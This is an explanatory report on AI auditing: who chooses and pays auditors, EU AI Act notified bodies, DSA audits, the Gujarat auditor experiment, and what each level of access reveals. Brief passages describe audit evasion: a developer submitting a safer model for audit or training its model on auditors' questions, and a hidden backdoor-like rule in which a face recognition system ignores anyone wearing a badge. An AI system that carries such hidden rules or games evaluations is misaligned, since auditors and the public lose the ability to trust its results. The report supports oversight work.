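Reviewers of AI systems usually describe themselves as independent, but the word covers very different arrangements. The White House accord requires "independent" auditors without defining independence, as Desai points out, so a firm that helped design a developer's controls could perhaps qualify to audit them. It is easier to judge a reviewer by asking five questions that have factual answers:

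1. Who chooses the reviewer, and can they replace the reviewer after a bad report?
2. Who pays, and does the money depend on the result?
3. What other links are there, such as consulting work, shares or the hope of a job?
4. Who controls the evidence, and could they have changed it or left something out?
5. Who decides what outsiders get to read?

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides what is published |
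|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Internal control under the AI Act | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Z-Inspection | The team and the owner together | Nobody | The owner | The team, within limits agreed with the owner |
| Notified body | Usually the provider | The provider | The provider, but the body can demand data and run tests | Nobody has to publish the report |
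| Outside evaluation of a frontier model | The developer | The developer or charitable funders | The developer | Whoever the contract names |

A reviewer may be independent of the developer in some respects but not in others. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators of frontier models need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. An evaluator funded by donations may therefore hesitate to publish something embarrassing, even though it has no financial reason to please the developer. Contracts between evaluators and developers are usually confidential, and sometimes the public doesn't even learn who the evaluator was.

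Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of AI agent audits from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the audited company gets 2. An auditor gets 3 if it has enforceable rights of access and somebody other than the audited company appoints and pays it. They grade the evidence separately, according to who could have altered it, and the lowest grade counts for the whole audit. That makes sense, because an auditor with no ties to a company can still draw the wrong conclusion from altered logs.

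However, their scale doesn't separate who chooses the reviewer from who pays. Under Article 75(1e) of the AI Act, the Commission chooses the notified body and the provider pays it, which falls somewhere between 2 and 3 on the scale. Z-Inspection's experts don't fit on the scale because they are unpaid.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask whether the reviewer relies on the same AI as the system under review. Suppose an AI system and an AI auditor each miss 20% of the system's faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4% of the faults. If they use the same language model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. More auditors of the same kind would hardly help, since at that correlation ten of them are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A person who repeats the most important checks by hand avoids much of this problem.

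### In what sense Z-Inspection is independent

Z-Inspection is strongest on financial independence, since the experts are unpaid and the owner contributes nothing. But Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers have limited time and contribute unevenly, and that past teams had to leave out useful work such as code reviews and security tests. Unpaid experts can also have interests of their own. Academics need case studies to publish, so they depend on owners willing to give them access.

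The owner's role is a bigger problem. Two of the 15 people on the model team come from the owner, and in the Copenhagen case the owners of the emergency-call tool co-authored the inspection report. Blomberg and Christensen, listed first and second on the paper about the tool's trial, also helped write the later paper on whether the tool should explain its alerts.

Co-authors normally approve the final text, so the owners could have objected to anything they disliked. There is no sign that they softened the report, which openly questions the tool's usefulness. But a reader can't tell where the outside experts would have been harsher on their own. It would be better if only the experts signed the report and the owners published a reply.

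Vetter and colleagues call their inspections "self-assessments" in one place and "independent third-party assessments" in another, and each term fits part of the process. Most of the people who judge the system are third parties, because they work elsewhere, take no money from the owner and have no stake in the product. The process is also partly a self-assessment. The owner asks for it, supplies the facts, sits on the team and decides what to do about the results, and no authority receives the report.

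An owner who advertised an inspection simply as an independent audit would therefore mislead people. Equating it with ALTAI, where no outsider looks at the answers, would be just as wrong. The evidence is the weakest part because, as Vetter and colleagues concede, owners may have reasons to withhold information and the process relies on their good faith.

### Notified bodies and Article 31

The AI Act has much stricter rules on business links. Under Article 31:

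- A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system.
- The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who is.
- They may not do anything that could compromise their judgment, which applies "in particular" to consultancy.
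- The body must have written procedures to protect its impartiality, and must follow them.

An exception lets the body use systems it needs for its own work, so it could have face recognition at its own entrance. The rule on consultancy is probably the most useful of the four. A firm that had advised the stadium company on how to test its face recognition system would find it awkward to conclude later that the tests were inadequate. It is less clear how far the rule applies when a sister company in the same group sells the advice.

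Article 31 leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because the provider usually picks and pays the notified body. A body with a reputation for refusing certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. Many EU product laws forbid notified bodies from tying their assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. Article 31, as adopted in 2024, has no such explicit ban, though its general duty of impartiality would presumably rule out a bonus for every certificate. It also doesn't limit how much of a body's income may come from one provider, or how many years the body may assess that provider.

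The Act also makes it harder to shop around. A provider can't apply to two bodies at once, and Article 45 requires a body to inform the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate. A provider that has been turned down will therefore find it hard to hide the refusal from another body. But these rules don't stop a provider from choosing a lenient body in the first place.

The shortage of notified bodies may help keep them independent for a while. A body with a long waiting list can easily replace a lost client, so the pressure to be lenient should be weakest in the first years and grow as more bodies compete for the same work. Outsiders would find it hard to notice this change, because the Act doesn't require notified bodies to publish their assessment reports.

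### What happened with audits under the Digital Services Act

Notified bodies have hardly any record under the AI Act yet, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, has already produced several rounds of compulsory outside audits. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

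This now concerns AI companies directly. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act sets more specific independence rules than Article 31 of the AI Act. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have proven expertise and objectivity. But the platform chooses the auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services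 Act* explains that, under the Commission's detailed rules, the platform must also verify the auditor's independence itself.

The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had carried out 17 of the 19 audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The auditors were often reluctant to use their own judgment. For example, Meta and EY agreed that EY would not interpret the law in its audit of Facebook (Holznagel 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*).

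EY therefore relied on Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but he found no place where EY questioned Meta's interpretation of the law. The big firms also stated in their reports that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

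Auditors also withheld their opinion on many duties that the Commission was already investigating. For Facebook and TikTok, these included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, arguably the most important in the law. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that Article 37 makes no exception for duties under investigation, and that an audit matters most where the authorities suspect a violation.

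By contrast, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on the duties under investigation, and some were negative. X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, and for the second round it hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on those duties. X was allowed to change auditors, and some other audit laws require companies to do so regularly. But every other auditor could see that the only firm to criticise a platform's risk management had lost the client.

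Some evidence also favours the auditors. According to Compact (2026), a Dutch journal on IT auditing, every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, and 19 of 23 platforms received negative opinions in the second round. A Commission official told MLex that the auditors had done the first round "diligently". The auditors were therefore willing to report violations, but mostly of narrower duties with clear rules. Part of their caution is probably due to the lack of accepted benchmarks for systemic risk, which a rule on fees would not have fixed.

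KPMG (2026) reports that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is one of the auditors, and it presents this as an improvement. The platforms may have improved, but the auditors may also have become more lenient. Someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits to find out.

The DSA requires platforms to publish the reports, so outsiders can read and debate them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) presented a searchable library of all the reports when the third round came out in late 2026. Nobody could build a similar library of notified bodies' assessments under the AI Act.

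### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose control over their auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, needed a new licence every two years, and could lose it for inaccurate reports.

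Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements, and many of the readings they reported were just below the legal limit. According to the researchers' summary of the study, auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

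The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
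4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the repeated ones earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes cut such false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same auditors were more truthful at the plants assigned to them, so the old system had not simply attracted dishonest people. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the most risk because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

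Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also explain why a single change might not have worked. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. And random assignment without a fixed price would not have guaranteed that the fee covered the cost of the measurements.

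### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the basic conflict of interest is the same when an AI provider pays a notified body, or a developer pays an evaluator, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would resist it better. The failure of the three-year limit in Gujarat also gives reason to doubt the DSA's ten-year limit. A very cheap AI audit should be as suspect as a 24,000-rupee pollution audit.

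The re-checks are harder to copy. Two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests that one of them was careless or lying. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way. A second notified body could rerun the stadium company's test on the same images and compare the error rates for each ethnic group. If it did this for one in five assessments and each rerun cost as much as the original test, testing costs would rise by 20%.

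An ethical inspection is different, because two good teams may find different problems. A bonus for agreement would punish an expert who noticed something the others missed. The same applies to much work on frontier models, such as open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave.

Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from than frontier AI does. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and the engineering colleges could do the re-checks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Random assignment in such a small field could easily send a specialist in biological risks to test a model for deception.

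The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could fine plants or cut off their electricity. Truthful reports would probably change less where nobody can act on them, as with Z-Inspection. The experiment therefore applies best to notified bodies, which work within a system of public enforcement and can often repeat each other's tests. Once there are enough notified bodies, a public authority could assign them to providers and collect the fees. Until then, it could use re-checks, which would still let providers choose their notified body.

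### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for frontier AI. Most of them come from financial auditing.

| Proposal | What it is meant to prevent | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of fees, shares and other ties | Hidden conflicts of interest | The conflict remains |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs at a developer and at an auditor | Auditors judging former colleagues or future employers | Excludes people who know the models well |
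| No shares in the audited company for lead auditors | Auditors who lose money by reporting a problem | Many experts own such shares, and those in private companies are hard to sell |
| A limit on income from one client | Auditors who can't afford to lose a client | There are few frontier developers |
| Standard contracts | Developers shopping for auditors who accept weak terms | Less room to adapt an audit to the company |
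| Accreditation, and a body that inspects auditors | Careless or dishonest auditors staying in business | Needs new laws and takes time |
| Assignment or payment by a third party | Auditors who want to please the company that hired them | Needs enough auditors, and someone to run and fund the system |

Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures and probably the weakest. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and plants all knew who paid the auditors and agreed that the reports were unreliable, but this did not make the reports more accurate.

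The limit on income from one client shows how badly rules from finance can fit a small industry. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If a specialist firm's only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, and it earned the same amount from each, every client would supply 16.7% of its fees and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients. A large accounting firm could easily stay within the limit, but the DSA audits are a reason for caution about leaving the work to such firms.

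Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise on cooling-off periods in which a developer's recent employees could work on narrow technical questions but could not lead the audit. A lead auditor might then simply sign off on what a former employee had written. They recognise this danger and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

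The paper is less definite about who should pay. The options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. But an insurer only cares about losses its policy covers, and might ignore discrimination, or a disaster too large for it to pay for. Two of the paper's authors also work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance for AI. The paper doesn't recommend an option, but calls for progress by the end of 2026. Stan reports that the signatories of the accord are instead due to hire their own auditors by that date.

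An accreditation scheme needs a profession to accredit. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, but CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the profession described in the law does not exist yet. Strict entry rules would worsen the shortage of auditors at first, but loose rules would let almost anyone in.

Even a fully independent auditor is of little use if the audit leaves out the important questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

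The auditors who criticised the accord have a commercial interest in rules for auditors. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, asks for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality checks. The audit firm A-LIGN is open about its commercial interest in its Federal News Network column and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

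Desai's four requests are reasonable, but they would still let developers choose and pay their auditors. That arrangement failed in Gujarat, and her firm depends on it.

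## Competence of the reviewer and access to the system

An auditor with no ties to the developer can still reach the wrong conclusion, either because they don't understand the system or because they haven't seen enough of it. How much they need to know and see depends on what they want to conclude:

| Conclusion | What the reviewer has to know | What the reviewer has to see |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows its own release procedure | Auditing, and how companies make decisions | Records of past releases, and the staff involved |
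| The stadium's face recognition system is about equally accurate for all ethnic groups | Statistics and biometric testing | The running system, with suitable test images |
| An attacker could not easily tamper with the system | Security engineering | The code, with permission to attack the system |
| The training data suit a hospital's patients | Medicine and data science | The data, and a record of where they came from |
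| The tool helps patients | Clinical research | The results of trials |

Very few people know enough to support all five conclusions. An expert on one may know little more than a layperson about another, so it is hard to judge a reviewer's competence without knowing what they intend to conclude.

### Inspection teams and notified bodies

Z-Inspection teams include people from the system's field of use as well as lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists, so they can assess whether a tool helps anyone as well as whether it works. But past teams did no code reviews, security reviews or red teaming (deliberate attempts to attack a system or make it misbehave) because, as Vetter and colleagues explain, too few qualified experts were available. Lack of access was not always the obstacle, since anyone could download the trained model that the Brescia team inspected. Without these reviews and tests,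 a team that notices no security problem still cannot conclude that the system is secure.

Nobody formally tests the inspectors' competence either. Vetter and colleagues advise choosing experts for their skills rather than their availability, which is hard with volunteers. They also concede that their method has no list of common pitfalls or required evidence. This lets a team follow up whatever matters in a particular case, but an inexperienced team may overlook something without realising it.

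A notified body's expertise is narrower, but a public authority has checked it. Article 31 of the AI Act requires the body to have staff who know the relevant types of AI system, the data they use, and the Act's requirements. It doesn't require the body to involve ethicists or people affected by the system. Its engineers should notice if the stadium company has tested its system on too few dark-skinned faces, but they don't have to ask whether a football club should scan 40,000 faces to find a handful of banned fans.

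### The codes in Annex XIV

An organisation that can assess voice recognition may know little about images. So when the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, it added Annex XIV, which uses three sets of codes to divide the work of notified bodies. A body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers.

| Set | What it describes | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | 0102 to 0112, one for each law in Section A of Annex I |
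| AIB | The biometric use | 0201 remote identification; 0202 categorisation; 0203 emotion recognition |
| AIH | The technology: rule-based AI | 0101 expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH | The technology: conventional machine learning | 0201 structured data; 0202 signals and audio; 0203 text; 0204 images and video; 0205 systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH | The technology: newer kinds of AI | 0301 generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models; 0401 other emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI" |

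The stadium company's system identifies people from a distance (AIB 0201) by applying machine learning to camera images (AIH 0204), so the company needs a notified body whose designation includes both codes. A body with AIB 0201 and AIH 0202 could assess a system that recognises people by their voices, but not this one. If the company added a language model that wrote a short report on each match for the security staff, its notified body would probably also need AIH 0301, because the codes for conventional machine learning exclude generative AI.

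The codes are quite coarse. AIH 0204 covers both a face recognition system and a tool that reads chest X-rays, so the biometric or product code has to indicate the rest of the expertise. It is also unclear which code covers most AI agents. AIH 0401 is for technologies "not covered by other codes", but an agent that runs on a language model seems to fall under AIH 0301, so a cautious organisation would apply for both.

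Annex XIV has no codes for recruitment, credit scoring or the other stand-alone uses that providers assess themselves. If the Commission extended outside assessment to CV-screening tools, it could add a code under Article 30(2), which lets it amend the list as technology and knowledge change.

During the transition, bodies that assess AI in medical devices or toys under the interim power hold a designation under product law, so they presumably have no AIH codes yet. If so, a manufacturer could not tell from the public database whether such a body has shown that it understands generative AI.

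### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. A certificate means a certification body has found such a system in place. The certificate does not cover the organisation's products. The company with the CV tool could hold one even though its tool shortlists women at two-thirds the rate of men, as long as it had a procedure for dealing with such results and followed it. A customer who saw the certificate on the company's website might easily think it applied to the tool.

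ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules, including rules on auditors' competence, to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It also requires certifiers to be impartial. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that this requirement covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor relies on the same AI as the audited company, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

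National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British body, UKAS, was running a pilot for certifiers that work with ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the company checks its own product, so all three could do their jobs perfectly without any outsider testing the product.

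### The UK's plan for an AI assurance profession

The UK government uses "AI assurance" for all services that evaluate whether an AI system is trustworthy, including audits. An estimated 12,500 people worked in this market in Britain, but the government found the quality of their services unclear. It cited a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. None of the certificates people held in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

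The government considered three ways to raise quality: certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes they use, or accredit their firms. It decided to start with the professionals. Certifying a process such as a bias audit might give the false impression that experts agree on how to do one, and the certification would be hard to update as methods improve. Certification could also be slow and expensive; under a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products, it took six months to a year on average. The firms' services seemed too varied for common accreditation requirements.

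These are good reasons to wait, but the first also applies to certifying people. An examiner can't easily test whether someone knows how to do a bias audit if experts disagree about the method. The government partly recognised this, because it wanted an agreed description of the necessary skills before any certification scheme.

Research with the Alan Turing Institute gave a rough idea of the skills AI auditors might need. All of them need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in. Those who audit technical systems need deeper knowledge of AI, while those who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

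In June 2026, the government announced a consortium to do the preparatory work. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* explains that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, whose members include UKAS, the standards and certification group BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year, the consortium is to produce:

- a framework of skills and competencies
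- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements on the information that assurance providers need from their customers
- recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should develop

The first three were still in progress in September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Britain still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body for AI assurance.

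A voluntary register would not stop anyone from selling audits without joining it. A code of ethics is a weak test of competence, because an honest auditor may still misread a test result. The register would be much more useful to customers if auditors had to pass an exam or complete supervised audits to join. BSI itself sells algorithm audits, so it has an interest in how the consortium defines a competent auditor.

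### What each level of access can reveal

The UK government describes a range of access from relevant documents alone to "white box" access, meaning the inner workings of a system. It helps to distinguish four levels, using the CV tool and the face recognition system as examples:

| Access | A fault it can reveal | Why the level before would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The CV company set its fairness threshold after it had seen the results | – |
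| Queries | The CV tool gives a lower score to the same CV if it includes a career break | The documents state that the tool ignores career breaks |
| Data | Many people in the face recognition company's test images also appear in its training images | The auditor's own tests show more errors, but not why the company's figure is lower |
| Internal parameters | The face recognition system ignores anyone who wears a certain badge | The auditor would have to try that badge by chance, and the company may have removed the images that taught the system this rule |

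The fault in the data could have a large effect on the reported error rate. Suppose that half of the 10,000 test images show people the system saw in training, and that it makes no mistakes on them. If it is wrong about 2% of the other 5,000, it makes 100 mistakes, and the company reports an error rate of 1%, half the rate for people the system has not seen. An auditor who could only query the system might measure 2% on other images, but the company could reply that those images were harder.

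The hidden rule about the badge is even harder to find from outside. If one image in a million contains the badge, an auditor who tries 10,000 random images has about a 1% chance of including one that does. Inspecting the parameters can reveal signs of such a rule, but it may not, because it is difficult to tell from a large neural network's parameters alone what it has learned.

Access through queries also varies. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. Auditors can switch such filters off at the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. They might find that the model answers readily and safety depends entirely on the filter. At the next level, they also compare statistical "signatures" of the audited model and the model that customers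 use, in case the company has submitted a safer model for the audit.

Better technical access does not replace interviews with staff or records of decisions. An auditor with all of a model's parameters would not learn from them that an engineer had objected to its release.

A reviewer with complete access can still be misled. The company may have altered its records, and Ghanem and Al-Bander add that even an unaltered record may cover less than it seems to. They cite a company that sells verification technology and checked its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. In 74 cases, its software had stopped reading at its upper limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The digital fingerprints of these records were correct, but they covered only the part that the software had read.

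Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation was completed, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. This rule is sensible and takes little effort to follow. For example, a log of the stadium system's alerts should list any matches during which the system had crashed.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have several reasons to refuse auditors access. The UK government reports that they worry about revealing confidential material such as training data. If they don't know what an auditor needs, they may also fear handing over too much and creating security or privacy risks. Others care more about selling the product than about the audit, or have never organised their records well enough to share them.

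Some of these problems have technical solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an auditor can test a system without taking a copy away. In principle, an enclave can also hide the auditor's questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass the test.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. This seems riskier. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, the auditors would depend on the product they were auditing, and the model might leave out problems the developer had missed. A person with permission to read the originals should at least check a sample.

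Contractual solutions are more familiar. A few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a shortened version. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems.

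Under such agreements, outsiders have to trust conclusions without seeing all the evidence. But refusing to sign them can limit what inspectors are able to check, as when the Copenhagen inspectors could not examine the model.

A developer's case for secrecy is strongest for the parameters of a very capable model, because of the danger of theft. It is much weaker for test results, incident reports and records of decisions, which an auditor can read in a locked room. A company that withholds these as trade secrets is probably protecting something other than its technology.

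### How established is AI auditing?

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work together, how the system fits into its surroundings, or how several AI systems affect one another. Such an audit might check whether a hospital's software garbles patients' records before they reach a diagnostic model, since the model could then give wrong answers even if it had passed every test of its own.

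The review, published in August 2026, began with 4,259 documents, of which 58 met its criteria. Davis and colleagues found very little agreement among them:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Different approaches to auditing | More than 28 |
| Qualities that the audits claim to assess, such as fairness or robustness | 33, with an average of seven per document |
| Documents that conceive or propose an approach rather than apply an existing one | 65.5% (38 of 58) |
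| Documents that use the word "auditor" | 44.8% (26 of 58) |
| Documents that refer to an established standard or certification | Fewer than 5% |

Some audits also covered less than their stated scope. One audit of systems that classify skin cancers measured only the models' performance. Only 10.3% of the documents dealt with compatibility, such as whether the parts of a system run matching versions of their software.

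Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where system audits have existed since the 1960s and require an independent outside auditor, a traceable procedure based on a standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. The 58 documents met the third requirement because the reviewers had selected them for it. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, though the review gives no exact count. Even the word "auditor" could mean an employee, and the documents rarely explained what qualifications the person needed.

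The review also reports that nearly 75% of the documents took an internal approach, but this figure probably deserves little weight. It is close to the share left after subtracting the 25.9% that involved outside vendors, and an audit can be external without involving a vendor. For example, the 58 documents include outside researchers' studies of TikTok and of police face recognition.

The review's searches ended in November 2024, before the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, EN 18286 and most of the work on audits of frontier developers. It relied mainly on academic databases, so it may have missed what audit firms do for their clients. It excluded ISO and IEEE standards, which are a likely place to find a standard procedure. Its results concern audits of whole systems and don't show how well researchers agree on narrower tasks.

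Some of those tasks are well established. Statisticians know how to compare error rates between groups, security firms know how to attack a computer system, and certifiers have long assessed management systems. But there is no accepted way to combine such work into a judgment on a whole AI system, and no agreement on who is qualified to make that judgment. It is therefore too early to call AI auditing an established method like financial auditing. Two competent firms could audit the same CV tool, measure different qualities and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a professional rule.

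## What follows from a finding, and who answers for a wrong one

If a review finds that the CV tool treats women unfairly, the company may have to correct the tool before selling another copy, or it may be free to ignore the report. The outcome depends more on the kind of review than on how serious the fault is.

| Review | What a serious finding leads to | What the public can see | What affected people can do |
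|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical inspection | The owner decides | What the team publishes, within limits agreed with the owner | Take part if the team invites them |
| Internal audit | Managers or the board decide | Usually nothing | Complain to the company |
| Internal control | The provider corrects the fault or doesn't sell | The declaration of conformity, but no failed assessments | Complain to an authority once the system is in use |
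| Notified body | It refuses, suspends or withdraws the certificate | The certificate, but not the assessment report | The same |
| Public authority | It orders correction or withdrawal, and can impose a fine | Decisions on violations, if the AI Office made them | Complain, without being able to force an investigation |

### After an inspection

The owner of an inspected system is free to ignore the recommendations. Vetter and colleagues say that getting owners to act on them is one of the main challenges and an open research question. They interviewed outside participants in past inspections to improve their method, but don't report how many recommendations the owners followed.

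The clearest change was to the main goal of the skin-lesion tool, which was easy to revise because the developers were still designing the tool. There is no equally clear example of a change to a system already in use, such as the Copenhagen tool.

It would help if owners had to answer each recommendation in writing and the team published the answers. An owner could still reject a recommendation, but outsiders would know which ones it had rejected and why.

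### When a provider or notified body finds the fault

Under internal control, a provider that finds its system doesn't meet the AI Act's requirements can't lawfully sign the declaration of conformity. It has to correct the fault or keep the system off the market. It doesn't have to tell anyone about the failed assessment, so outsiders can't know how often internal control stops a noncompliant system.

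The duties are stricter once the system is on sale. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately and inform its customers. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory shortlist could count as one.

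A notified body that discovers a fault after certification has to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal. If the stadium company lost its certificate, it could no longer sell its face recognition system, but only a public authority could make football clubs switch off the systems they already use.

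### Orders and fines

A market surveillance authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system from the national market. Article 99 of the Act also sets these maximum fines:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a prohibited purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
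| Breaking the rules for high-risk systems, including those for deployers and notified bodies | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower one for a small or medium-sized company. In July 2026, the European Union extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized one, for the violations in the last two rows. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks the rules for high-risk systems now faces a fine of at most €3 million, down from €15 million. Member states also decide whether their public bodies can be fined, so the Copenhagen emergency service might face no fine.

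The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. Under the July amendment, it can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff. Before it decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then offer commitments, which the AI Office can make legally binding instead of continuing the case.

If the company ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for every day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, that would be up to €500,000 a day.

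The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and violations, with the company's name and any penalty. National authorities, which will supervise most providers of high-risk systems, don't have this duty. Their fines may therefore attract much less attention, and publicity could worry a company more than the fine.

### What affected people can do

Anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to investigate. The amended Act also lets the AI Office use its powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. But no outsider can make a provider repeat its internal control or a notified body reopen an assessment.

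Employers must tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them, so a rejected job applicant should at least know that one was involved. Article 86 also gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. But the applicant can't tell from one rejection that the tool shortlists women at two-thirds the rate of men, because showing that requires the results for hundreds of applicants.

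Equality bodies are better placed to get those results. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the authority to organise a test. These powers are probably more useful against discrimination than the right to complain, because they don't depend on one applicant noticing a pattern.

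The Act doesn't give victims compensation, so they have to rely on other laws.

### A clean result for a harmful system

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve a system that goes on to harm people. A provider can still face action after its system passes a conformity assessment. Under Article 82, an authority can order changes even to a system that complies with the Act if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

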